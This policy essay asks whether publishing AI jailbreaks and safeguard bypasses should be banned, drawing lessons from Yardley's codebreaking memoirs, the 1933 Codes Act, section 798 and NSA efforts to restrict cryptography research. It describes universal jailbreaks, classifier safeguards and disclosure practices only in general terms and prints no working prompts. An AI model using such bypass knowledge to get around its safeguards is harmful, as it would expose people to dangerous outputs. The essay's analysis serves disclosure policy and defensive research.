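# Banning the Publication of AI Jailbreaks and Vulnerabilities: Lessons from the 1933 Codes Act and Later Disclosure Laws

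## What a ban on publishing AI flaws would restrict

A ban on publishing AI flaws would make it an offence to tell the public how to get an AI system to do what its developer meant to prevent. An American precedent is a 1933 law that made it a crime for people with government access to publish diplomatic codes and messages. It is now a practical question whether a similar law could hinder the misuse of AI without restricting the research that finds and repairs its flaws, because companies sell models with dangerous abilities to the public and rely on safeguards to keep those abilities out of reach.

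Anthropic's Claude models are a good example. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only selected partners got access to it. Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, was the same model with stronger safeguards. The November 2026 versions keep this arrangement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two are one model and differ only in their safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

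Outsiders keep finding ways past such safeguards. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that every system it examined could be bypassed in some way, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It also found that safeguards were improving. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models by attacking them, tried four leading models under identical conditions and broke the safeguards of two. Governments have begun to react to single findings. The United States, for example, put export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026.

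### Vulnerabilities and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner meant to prevent. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* gives much the same definition for software and hardware, and adds that the harm can be as small as a leaked email address or as large as bodily injury. (CERT/CC is an American coordination centre that has brokered repairs between the finders and the makers of faulty software since 1988.)

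A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic trains its model to decline dangerous requests and also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. As a safety margin, it sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and some jailbreaks unblock only those. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a few forbidden tasks, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's testing, Xander Davies likened a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get accurate, harmful information, rather than a single toxic reply.

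Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws so that someone can fix them. A red-teamer and a criminal may type the same things. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says that legitimate attacks on computer networks differ from harmful ones in who carries them out and with what authorisation. A law about publication faces the same difficulty, because the text of a jailbreak is identical whoever posts it.

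The phrase "AI vulnerability" also covers ordinary bugs in the software around a model, such as one that lets a customer into another customer's account. Companies often handle such bugs separately from jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. (Rich Barton-Cooper has found several universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI.) Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, prefer the broader term "flaw", which includes algorithmic faults that do harm without being security holes. A ban drafted that broadly could cover a report that a hiring model treats women unfairly, even though such a report would not help attackers.

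For the law, the most important difference between a software flaw and a jailbreak is that the flaw is usually easier to fix. A software flaw is usually a mistake in the code, which the maker can correct in a new version without removing anything users need. Anyone who installs that version is safe from that flaw. A jailbreak may rely on something that makes the model useful, such as its readiness to follow unfamiliar instructions. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets assessors raise the rating where one "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". The company can always block more requests, but a stricter filter also stops defenders who want to check their own code for flaws. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and considers software flaws easier to find and patch. CSET, a research centre at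 Georgetown University, had similarly concluded in an early report on machine learning that patches often fixed only part of a vulnerability, and cost money or reduced performance.

Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks on the ground that repair takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They could both be right if Google means removing the underlying weakness and its critics mean blocking a reported technique. A rule against publishing before repair would have to specify which of these counts as repair. If the weakness itself must be removed, a researcher who finds a jailbreak may never be allowed to publish it, whereas one who finds a software flaw can publish once the patch is out.

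### Four kinds of information

Suppose Ines, a researcher with an ordinary paid account, finds a universal jailbreak in a model sold by a company called Corvid. She could publish any of the following.

| Kind of information | What Ines would publish |
|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | A statement that Corvid's model has a universal jailbreak |
| How severe it is | Which forbidden tasks it unblocks, how reliably, and how far the answers go beyond what other tools already give |
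| How it works | The weakness in the safeguards and the general method of getting past it |
| A ready-to-use tool | The full prompts, or a program that sends them, for any stranger to copy |

Saying only that a flaw exists gives an attacker little except a reason to keep trying. Even so, CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate* lists as an open question whether people may admit to knowing of a flaw without giving details. Hints can be enough for a skilled person to work out the details. Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build a working attack from a public report, or by studying the patch meant to fix the flaw.

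Publishing a jailbreak's severity can be fairly safe. Anthropic's draft scale adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Ines could report the first three without revealing her method. The fourth depends on what she does next, because a technique that is already public gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing the method therefore makes the jailbreak more severe on Anthropic's scale, which publishing only the rating need not do.

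Whether to publish the method itself is a hard question, because other developers need it to test their own models and attackers can use it to break them. According to CERT/CC's *Public Awareness*, disclosure is meant to provoke action and fails if the recipient learns too little to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has run out, but would withhold the full prompts and the harmful answers. CSET, by contrast, once recommended that disclosures include working attacks, arguing that attacks on machine-learning systems were brittle and more useful as warnings than as weapons. That advice was sensible for attacks that seldom worked outside the laboratory, but it does not apply to a universal jailbreak, which is dangerous because it keeps working.

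### One finding under three practices

Under full disclosure, Ines publishes the details without waiting for a fix. She posts her prompts that evening, and Corvid's engineers learn of the problem when everyone else does. Corvid's customers can decide overnight whether to switch the model off. Rival developers can try the prompts on their own products, and other researchers can confirm that Ines is right. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists these as the usual arguments for full disclosure, along with the pressure that informed customers put on the maker. But until Corvid fixes the problem, anyone can use what she posted. The trade outlet SC Media describes a case from ordinary software. In 2021 researchers posted attack code for PrintNightmare, a flaw in a Microsoft product, before Microsoft had a working patch, which led to emergency measures worldwide.

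Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Ines writes to Corvid with her evidence and proposes a ninety-day embargo, during which nobody may publish the reported flaw. Corvid reproduces the jailbreak, trains a classifier to block it and perhaps warns other developers in confidence. On the agreed date, both sides publish an account without the full prompts. CERT/CC regards this approach as the best balance of the competing interests.

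Corvid may instead dispute the severity, ask for another year or fail to answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A researcher in that position ordinarily has some leverage because, as CERT/CC observes, coordinated disclosure can turn into full disclosure when the parties cannot agree on a date. A ban would take that leverage from Ines unless it set its own deadline or let someone other than Corvid allow her to publish.

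Under permanent secrecy, the public never learns of the finding. Ines may tell no one, or she may report it under a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. Anthropic and OpenAI use such agreements in programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already resolved, unless it consents to disclosure. There is a reasonable case for keeping the gravest flaws secret. CERT/CC accepts that it may be prudent to withhold a report indefinitely if exploiting the flaw could endanger lives, until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems. But it says the decision should stay provisional and should lapse if evidence appears that adversaries know of the flaw or are using it.

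The condition is there because of rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds a flaw that has been kept secret. If a criminal finds Ines's jailbreak six months later, her silence no longer keeps it from attackers, but customers and other developers whose models have the same weakness still don't know about it. Corvid might have quietly repaired its own model by then. CERT/CC warns that silent fixes to ordinary software reach far fewer machines, because people put off installing an update when they see no reason for it. Corvid runs its model on its own computers, so its fix protects all its customers at once, but it does nothing for a rival's model. Nobody can say how often secrecy works well, because the flaws it successfully hides can't be observed.

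### Whom a ban would bind, and for what

A legislature can restrict searching for flaws or telling others about them. Ines could still probe Corvid's model under a ban on publication, but a ban on probing would stop her before she had anything to publish. She may already be breaking a private rule, because developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. Publishing a jailbreak can also expose a researcher to penalties for probing, since it usually means admitting to having looked for the flaw. A safe harbour addresses this risk through a rule or promise that nobody will prosecute or sue over research that meets stated conditions. Without one they can rely on, some researchers will give up lawful and useful work for fear of legal trouble, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

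A ban would also have to define "publishing". The term might cover only public posts, or it might include a private message to a rival developer, a government agency or even Corvid. The law could punish Ines after publication, or it could impose a prior restraint, meaning a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it is published.

Bans also differ in whom they restrict. An insider rule, like the 1933 statute, binds only people who got the information through a position of trust, such as government employment, while a general ban binds anyone who publishes the information, however they got it. Non-disclosure agreements resemble a private insider rule, since they bind only those who sign.

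Applied to AI, an insider rule could cover a developer's staff and the outside testers who see a model before release. These people may know which reported flaws remain unfixed and how the classifiers work, so their silence offers some protection. The rule would not cover Ines, who held no position of trust and learned what she knows by using a publicly sold product, which is how many jailbreaks are found. To stop her, the legislature would need a general ban, which would also bind the journalist who reports her finding and the second researcher who makes it independently. A general ban would most affect the people who are most likely to tell Corvid about the problem.

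### The case against publication and the case for it

People who want to restrict publication argue that once a universal jailbreak is published, others can copy it without the skill or time needed to find one, and that publication cannot be undone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave oppose indefinite secrecy but accept much of this argument. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks, and they consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has patched it.

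Defenders of publication argue that developers have reasons to delay repairs, which cost money and irritate customers whose harmless requests the new filter blocks. If only the company knows of a flaw, it can put off fixing it. Publication makes delay embarrassing and warns customers and other developers who would otherwise keep trusting a broken safeguard. It also lets outsiders hold the company to account, which matters because developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and like to advertise how well their models performed in testing.

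Anthropic, though itself a developer, writes that the security community and the US government have long considered responsible public disclosure a net gain for defenders. That judgement comes from software, where a patch usually follows the report. Flaws in AI models sometimes remain unfixed even after publication. FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a jailbreak already public for one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek worked unchanged on its successor. British officials have been cautious about applying the lesson from software to AI. In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute welcomed programmes that invite outsiders to report ways past safeguards, but said more research was needed on questions including how public those programmes should be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard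 Bypass Threats*.

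## Yardley's books and the 1933 Act

Congress passed the 1933 Act in response to Herbert Yardley, who had run a secret codebreaking office for the US government and later published what it had done. The House first passed a ban that would have applied to anyone who published coded material, including newspapers. The version that became law ten weeks later applied only to government insiders.

### The Cipher Bureau

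Yardley joined the State Department in 1912 as a code clerk and telegrapher. On the night shift he began trying to solve the department's own codes, and by his own account he needed less than two hours to read a 500-word message to President Wilson from one of Wilson's advisers. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a National Security Agency biography, reports that he was appalled by how easy it was. When the United States entered the First World War, the Army made him head of its codebreaking section, which had 151 staff by November 1918.

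In May 1919 the State and War Departments agreed to keep a smaller peacetime office, the Cipher Bureau, later famous as the American Black Chamber. It worked from a brownstone house in New York, used a company that sold commercial code books as cover, and paid its staff in cash from a secret payroll. Embassies received many of their instructions as coded telegrams over commercial cables, and the telegraph companies gave the bureau copies. A diplomatic code replaced words and phrases with groups of letters, so an analyst who worked out what the groups meant could read every message in that code until the sender changed it. Yardley, who knew no Japanese, promised to solve Japan's diplomatic code within a year or resign, and he solved it in five months.

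The solution was most useful at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where the great powers negotiated limits on their battleships. Japan was holding out for seven tons of warships for every ten of America's. On 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates in code that they could accept six if pressed. The bureau had an English translation four days later. The American negotiators then kept pressing, and Japan gave way after about a week. Other decrypts were less valuable. According to NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), some arrived late and covered matters already in the newspapers, though they still helped to confirm or refute press reports.

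After the conference, a budget cut in 1924 reduced the bureau to six people, and the telegraph companies grew reluctant to hand over messages. In 1929 the new Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, withdrew its funding. People usually explain the decision with the remark attributed to him, "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail", but according to the NSA history, money was the likelier reason. The Army was also moving its codebreaking to another branch, which offered Yardley a job at a salary it expected him to refuse, and he did. For the next few years nobody in the US government was reading foreign diplomatic codes.

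### *The American Black Chamber*

Yardley had no pension and no civil service status, and the Depression was beginning. He went home to Indiana and wrote *The American Black Chamber*, which came out on 1 June 1931 after extracts in the *Saturday Evening Post*. The book described how the bureau worked and which countries' codes it had solved, and printed translations of telegrams Tokyo had sent to its delegates at the naval conference. Readers could see that the Americans had known Japan's fallback position during the negotiations.

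Yardley said he published because he needed the money and felt that the government had treated him badly. He also argued that the secrets were harmless because the government had given up codebreaking, and that the public ought to know how weak America's own codes were. His claim that the secrets were harmless is hard to reconcile with a 1924 letter he wrote as head of the bureau, in which he opposed disclosing anything about codes because "it warns other governments of our skill and makes our work more difficult". His stated concern about American codes is easier to believe, since he had sent his superiors a hundred-page memorandum on the subject in 1917.

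The State Department denied knowing Yardley. Officials considered prosecuting him but feared that a trial would embarrass the government and compromise more secrets, as *Curtain Around Cryptography* (Lardner, 1986) recounts, citing a history of the NSA by James Bamford. They also considered suppressing the book but found no precedent or legal basis for doing so. Before publication, the Army's chief lawyer had advised that the Army could do little or nothing to stop the articles. The Army also could not court-martial Yardley, because his resignation from his reserve commission had taken effect the day before the first article appeared.

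The obvious law to use was the Espionage Act of 1917, which punishes various ways of passing on defence secrets. *The Espionage Statutes and Publication of Defense Information* (Edgar and Schmidt, 1973) concludes that neither the executive nor Congress thought the Act covered Yardley's book, but Edgar and Schmidt could not establish why. Officials may have doubted that a foreign embassy's telegrams were "information respecting the national defense". They may also have thought that publishing a book did not count as "communicating" information under the Act. Lardner emphasises that the government would also have had to prove that Yardley intended to injure the United States, and by all accounts he did not.

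### The seized manuscript

Yardley's next book used more of the raw material. He had kept copies of the bureau's translations and gave them to a young journalist, Marie Stuart Klooz, who turned them into *Japanese Diplomatic Secrets, 1921–22*. The first publisher he approached rejected it and alerted the Justice Department. In September 1932, three Army officers visited him in Indiana and read out a demand for any official documents he held, but left without any. Yardley said he had none that could injure the country.

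The manuscript then went to Macmillan in New York, and the government impounded it on 20 February 1933. According to the NSA biography, a US marshal seized it at the publisher's office. According to Lardner, Macmillan's president, a former military intelligence officer, delivered it to a grand jury. The prosecutor, Thomas Dewey, threatened to bring charges unless Yardley stopped trying to publish, and Yardley gave in. Lardner doubts that the seizure was legal, since the government relied on an espionage statute that again required intent to injure. The government kept the manuscript for 47 years.

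The government had therefore stopped the second book before any new law existed, but officials wanted stronger legal authority for future cases. They also expected that publishing more decoded telegrams would anger Japan just before an international economic conference due in 1933. The State Department asked for legislation, the Justice Department helped draft it, and Representative Hatton Sumners of Texas introduced it as H.R. 4220 on 27 March.

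### From the bill to the Act

The NSA's archive holds both the bill, which had three sections, and U.S. Congress' *An Act For the protection of Government records* (1933), which is a single sentence.

| | Bill as introduced, 27 March 1933 | Act as approved, 10 June 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could commit the offence | Government employees, for mishandling records; "whoever", for publishing | Only people who have or had access "by virtue of" employment by the United States |
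| Material | Any government record; anything "prepared in any official code"; papers taken from officials; messages in transit between US offices or between a foreign government and its mission | Diplomatic codes; anything prepared, or purportedly prepared, in them; messages in transit between a foreign government and its mission in the United States |
| Facts drawn from the material | Covered, even if they only purported to come from it | No equivalent |
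| Harmful purpose | Necessary for most of the offences, but not for publishing coded matter | Not necessary |
| Proof of that purpose | The act itself counted as sufficient evidence unless rebutted | No such clause |
| Maximum penalty | Three years and $2,000 for mishandling records, with loss of office; ten years and $10,000 for publishing | Ten years and $10,000 |

Suppose a newspaper had printed an American ambassador's coded report on a famine. Under the bill, prosecutors would have had to show only that the editor published it wilfully and without authority. If the editor had instead printed an ordinary memorandum that a clerk had leaked, prosecutors would also have had to show a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interest of the United States". But the bill's last section let the jury infer that purpose from the publication, so in practice the editor would have had to prove an innocent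 motive.

In its report, *Protection of Government Records* (1933), the House Judiciary Committee broadened the bill by adding the words "furnish to another, publish, or offer for sale" to the section on employees, which had covered selling and destroying records but not publishing them. The committee promised to respect freedom of speech and of the press. It also said that the bill was meant to stop "baseless or damaging reports" that purported to come from official documents, so a fabricated leak, like a real one, could have been a crime.

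On 3 April the House passed the bill by 103 votes to 27, under a rule that limited debate. Two members objected that it could stop a reporter from uncovering corruption in a government department, and a member of the Judiciary Committee conceded that it would broadly prohibit newspaper publication. *State Secrets* (1933), a wire report in the Nelson Evening Mail, called the bill one of the most drastic measures ever proposed in peacetime and traced it to the attempted publication of a book about the naval conference.

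News organisations forced the change by demanding revisions once they saw what the House had passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected a vague ban on publishing government documents of every kind and cut the bill down to the single sentence about employees. Edgar and Schmidt have no doubt that the committee acted out of concern for press freedom. Senator Key Pittman told the Senate that the House version had made certain acts by the press criminal and that "all of that portion of the measure has been eliminated". He read out a letter in which the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, whose own department had asked for the law, said he had never contemplated such effects on the press.

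Senators then asked in debate what would happen if an official leaked a decoded message and a newspaper printed it. The answer was that the newspaper would be guilty only if it had conspired with the official or aided and abetted the breach. Someone outside the government who found decoded messages by chance and published them would commit no offence. The Senate passed the shortened bill on 10 May, the House accepted it with almost no discussion, and President Roosevelt signed it on 10 June.

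The final text spared newspapers but closed the gaps that had let Yardley escape punishment, and in some ways it was harsher on insiders than the bill. It no longer required a harmful purpose, so an official who published a code out of patriotism was as guilty as one who did it for money. It also covered anyone who "shall have had" access, whereas the bill's section on employees referred only to people "having" it, which might not have included Yardley, who had left the service in 1929.

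### What the Act leaves free

Popular accounts often make the Act sound like a general secrecy law. Smithsonian magazine's *The Spy Who Exposed the Secrets of the Black Chamber* says it made unauthorised disclosure of classified information a crime, and adds that the government more recently used "Title 18" against Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013. Title 18 is the whole federal criminal code, and the 1933 Act is only section 952 of it, which does not mention classification. Lardner tells the story well but summarises section 952 as a ban on disclosing diplomatic codes, leaving out that it binds only people with access through government employment.

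The 1933 Act was a separate law, not an amendment to the Espionage Act. It is chapter 57 in the session laws of the U.S. Congress (1933). The current version, the U.S. Code's *Diplomatic codes and correspondence* (2024), is in the chapter on foreign relations. It is the same law Roosevelt signed, except for small wording changes in 1948 and a revised fine in 1994.

The Act did not stop outsiders from studying codes or publishing what they found. A mathematician who solved a foreign government's code without access to official material could publish the solution without violating the Act. So could a newspaper that obtained a solution, provided it had not helped an official leak it. Nor did the Act restrict the book of puzzles Yardley had already published, which taught readers the basics of codebreaking. In 1934 he published a spy novel that was a thinly disguised account of his own career.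 One advertisement for it, when dipped in water, revealed a hidden message describing him as the only author ever "Gagged by an Act of Congress".

The wording also leaves a gap for insiders. Section 952 forbids publishing a code, matter prepared in one, or an intercepted message. On a plain reading, an ex-official who said only that the United States had been reading Japan's telegrams would have published none of these. The bill would have covered his statement through a clause on facts "purporting to be contained in" such matter, but the Act omits that clause. Of the four kinds of information Ines could publish about her jailbreak, the Act restricts the equivalent of the full prompts but does not clearly cover a bare statement that the flaw exists.

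### Section 798

Congress returned to the subject after the Second World War, when thousands of people who knew about wartime codebreaking were going back to civilian life. In October 1945 the U.S. House of Representatives debated a bill on disclosures from coded messages, with Sumners again in charge, but the bill failed. It would have covered anything ever sent in an American or foreign code. Critics said it would have kept General Wainwright, who had commanded the defence of Corregidor, from publishing his memoirs, because so much military business had been sent in code.

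The armed services kept asking for a better law. In 1948 the acting Secretary of the Navy, John Kenney, explained in a letter to Congress that the Espionage Act protected information about codes only if the government could prove an intent to injure the United States, and that the 1933 Act protected only diplomatic codes. His draft bill did not cover the contents of ordinary American messages, which had caused most of the trouble in 1945. The Senate accepted an amendment from the American Society of Newspaper Editors, and the bill became law in 1950 as section 798.

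Section 798 is a general ban on a narrow subject. It applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully publishes classified information in any of these categories, or passes it to an unauthorised person:

- the nature, preparation or use of any American or foreign code;
- the design or use of equipment for codes or for intercepting communications;
- the communications intelligence activities of the United States or any foreign government;
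- anything obtained by intercepting a foreign government's communications, if the publisher knows that it came from there.

The person need not have worked for the government or meant any harm. Edgar and Schmidt call this law "a model of precise draftsmanship" and the rest of the espionage laws close to incomprehensible. It closes the gap in section 952, because a statement that the United States was reading Japan's telegrams would concern American communications intelligence activities. The only express exception is for information that a congressional committee lawfully demands.

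The law's reach then depends on what the government decides to classify. Edgar and Schmidt argued in 1973 that defendants should be able to challenge that decision, because the committees behind the law had said that classification must in fact serve national security. A federal appeals court later took the opposite view when Christopher Boyce, a code-room clerk accused of selling satellite secrets to the Soviet Union, objected that the information was available in standard engineering textbooks. The court held that section 798 required only that the information be classified, whether or not the classification was proper. This is an alarming precedent for a law about published flaws, because people who publish a flaw may have no defence even if they can show that others already knew about it.

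By 1986, according to Lardner, nobody had faced charges under section 952, which he thought had become a dead letter because it covered only diplomatic codes. But several people had gone to prison under section 798, including Boyce, who got forty years, and a former NSA employee who got seven years in 1954 for passing secrets to a Dutch friend. Both men had held positions of trust, and the government had never used the section against a news organisation. The Congressional Research Service (2016) found that prosecutors had likewise used the statutes on publishing defence secrets almost exclusively against individuals with access to classified information.

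A threat of prosecution can influence a publisher even if no charges follow. In 1986 CIA director William Casey learned that the *Washington Post* had an article on American intelligence capabilities, and he asked the Justice Department to seek a court order against it. After the department refused, he warned the paper that he would recommend criminal charges under section 798 if it published. When Lardner, a *Post* reporter, wrote about the dispute, the paper had still not decided whether to print the article. No court had ruled on whether the Constitution would allow such a prosecution, so the editors had to decide without knowing how great the legal risk was.

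### What the book cost

The case for a ban in 1933 was that Yardley's first book had done serious damage, and there is good evidence that Japan took notice. In August 1931 the communications department of the Japanese Foreign Ministry asked to buy 138 copies to show its embassies how vulnerable their codes were. The ministry soon began replacing its hand-operated systems with cipher machines. In October the US Navy reported that "a foreign power" had completely changed how it sent naval information, and that working out the new methods would occupy the Navy's whole codebreaking staff for at least two years. The NSA biography attributes both changes to the book. A reviewer writing in a CIA journal about a later Yardley biography also says that the outraged Japanese set out to change their systems.

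In that biography, however, the historian David Kahn denies that Yardley's book caused Japan to change its codes or hurt American codebreaking. He argues that Japan would have changed them anyway, according to the Times Higher Education review *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor*. One detail in the NSA's account supports him. The Japanese navy had probably developed the machine that the Foreign Ministry used, and if it was ready within months of the book's publication, work on it had probably begun earlier. The purchase of 138 copies shows that officials wanted to frighten their embassies into better habits, but it is weaker evidence that the book made them adopt machines.

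A memorandum prepared for a senior CIA official in 1967 says that in June 1930 Yardley sold the Japanese embassy his methods and the news that America had broken Japan's codes, for $7,000. Smithsonian magazine treats the sale as fact. *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, by the NSA historian Nedved (2023), finds no solid evidence that he willingly gave Japan intelligence, and Kahn agrees that he was no traitor. If the sale did happen, Japan's codemakers knew the secret a year before the public did, and the book could have taught them little. The book would still have put them under pressure to act, because many in the Japanese government blamed the Foreign Minister, who had been ambassador in Washington during the conference, for not changing the code.

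The damage does not seem to have lasted long. The Army began work on the Foreign Ministry's new machine cipher only in 1936 and solved it fairly quickly. It broke the more complex successor, Purple, in September 1940. The House committee that recommended section 798 nevertheless blamed Yardley for America's inability to read important Japanese military messages just before Pearl Harbor. Lardner calls this misleading and cites the breaking of Purple. His reply does not fully answer the committee, since Purple carried diplomatic messages and the committee was writing about military ones. But the committee gave no evidence that a book about diplomatic codes had affected the naval and army codes Japan was using ten years later, in 1941.

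Some Americans in the field thought the book had done good. Frank Rowlett, one of the country's best codebreakers of the 1930s and 1940s, said that Yardley's disclosures "helped us a lot more than it hurt us", and Nedved credits them with pushing the United States towards the machine ciphers that protected its messages in the war. Nedved's verdict deserves somewhat less weight because he says he set out to write about Yardley's contributions. Rowlett's is harder to dismiss because he worked on breaking the systems that Japan adopted after the book.

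Harm from publication also depends on whether the adversary reads what is published. In 1942 the *Chicago Tribune*'s stories about the Battle of Midway revealed that the United States had broken a Japanese code. Edgar and Schmidt note that the Roosevelt administration considered prosecuting the paper, but later concluded that Japan had apparently not noticed the stories. A public trial could have alerted Japan to the broken code. Yardley's book, by contrast, could not have gone unnoticed, because it sold thousands of copies in Japan and two major newspapers there serialised it.

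The Act came too late to protect the central secret. By June 1933 everyone who cared knew that the Cipher Bureau had read Japan's telegrams, and Japan was already changing its systems. The Act could still keep the text of thousands of unpublished messages out of print. This spared both governments some embarrassment but protected no working source of intelligence, since the codes were more than ten years old. The Act could also deter other officials from writing books like Yardley's. That was probably its main value, though nobody can measure how many it deterred.

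### What carries over to AI flaws

Under an insider rule for AI developers, an engineer who posted Corvid's list of unrepaired jailbreaks would be in much the same position as Yardley. A law modelled on the 1933 Act could name the material it protects, such as working prompts and classifier settings, and leave people free to say that a flaw exists. Its drafters would have to decide whether to make motive irrelevant, as the Act did. Yardley said he was warning the country about its own weak codes, but that would have been no defence under the Act. If the new law followed the Act on this point, an engineer who published because Corvid had ignored a dangerous flaw for a year could not use that reason as a defence either.

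Ines, with her ordinary account, resembles the outsider whom senators in 1933 expressly left alone. Keeping her jailbreak secret also protects less, because anyone who pays for Corvid's model can look for it, whereas solving Japan's code took an expert months of work and a supply of intercepted telegrams.

Section 798 would apply to outsiders, but it depends on classification, which requires that the government already hold the secret. The government usually doesn't know about a jailbreak when a researcher finds it, so it has nothing to classify until somebody reports it. A law of this kind would therefore need an agency to receive reports and decide which to restrict. If courts followed the Boyce ruling, another researcher who later found a restricted jailbreak independently, and knew of the restriction, might commit a crime by publishing it, even if many other people had also found it.

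The greatest difference is who needed the repair. Yardley exposed a weakness in Japan's codes, and the United States wanted it to stay open so that it could keep reading the telegrams. Both American laws protect that kind of advantage. For Japan, the book was a late but useful vulnerability report, and the Foreign Ministry circulated it to the people whose messages were at risk. With an AI model, the public is in Japan's position. Corvid's customers, and anyone a misused model could harm, depend on a safeguard that has failed, and they are better off if somebody repairs it.

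## The NSA and unclassified cryptography, from 1977 to December 2026

The 1933 Act and section 798 protect the government's own secrets, so they gave it little power over codes that outsiders invented. That hardly mattered while nearly everyone who worked on codes worked for a government. In the 1970s, however, banks and other businesses began sending sensitive data between computers, and university researchers began publishing research on cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had no law designed for this. It first tried patent law, then asked researchers to show it their papers voluntarily. In late 2026 it was reportedly making requests again, this time to companies whose AI models had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

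### A letter about export law

Until 1976, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could write to each other safely. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. A recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps a second key secret for decrypting it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA. *Scientific American* described it that August and invited readers to write in for the full paper.

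On 7 July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society that was publishing much of this work. American law treated encryption equipment as a munition, and anyone who exported munitions or technical information about them needed a licence. Meyer warned that papers in the society's journals and talks at its conferences could count as unlicensed exports, because foreigners would read or hear them. His letter gave a home address but no employer, and reporters at *Science* soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied prompting the letter, and a Senate committee concluded in 1978 that he had acted on his own.

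The letter still made MIT and Stanford cautious. MIT held back the RSA paper while lawyers considered the matter, so thousands of people who had asked for copies waited until December. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present their work at a conference at Cornell in October. Stanford's lawyer advised that the university could more easily defend a professor than a student if the government prosecuted. Hellman therefore gave their talks while they stood beside him, and the government prosecuted nobody.

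In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. The State Department left the rules as they were, and researchers worried for two more years that the government would enforce them. The opinion became widely known only in 1980, when a House subcommittee held hearings.

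### Two secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials a firmer power by letting defence agencies inspect patent applications that might bear on national security. If an agency objects to disclosure, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, and an inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. The Act applies even to people who have never worked for the government or taken its money.

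In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the office issued such orders on two applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a device for encrypting computer data. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and three partners had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens'-band radios. Both men went to the press. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested that the order violated academic freedom, and the government withdrew it in June. Nicolai, who had no university to support him, waited until October for his order to be withdrawn.

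Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic error. He defended the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed. He thereby conceded that silencing one inventor among many had protected nothing, because comparable ideas were already public.

The Act was also an odd control on publication, since it could restrict only people who applied for a patent. If Davida had sent his design straight to a journal, the Patent Office would have had no application on which to issue an order.

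### Voluntary review

Inman concluded that the agency needed an arrangement with the universities. At his urging, the American Council on Education, which represents them, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida, several mathematicians, two university heads and the NSA's chief lawyer. They worked without classified evidence, so they largely had to trust the agency's view that a published paper could damage national security.

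In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would tell cryptographers which subjects concerned it and invite them to submit their manuscripts. If it objected to a passage, it would ask the author to change or withhold it, and would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member advisory committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from the Council's nominees. Authors could refuse to submit a paper, and those who did submit one could still publish it over the agency's objection.

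Davida, the only dissenter, argued that the agency had not shown any harm from published research, and that even voluntary restraint would discourage people from entering a field the country needed for protecting computer data. He called the effort unnecessary, divisive, wasteful and chilling, and thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. The majority accepted review partly because it feared the alternative was legislation, which Inman had discussed publicly.

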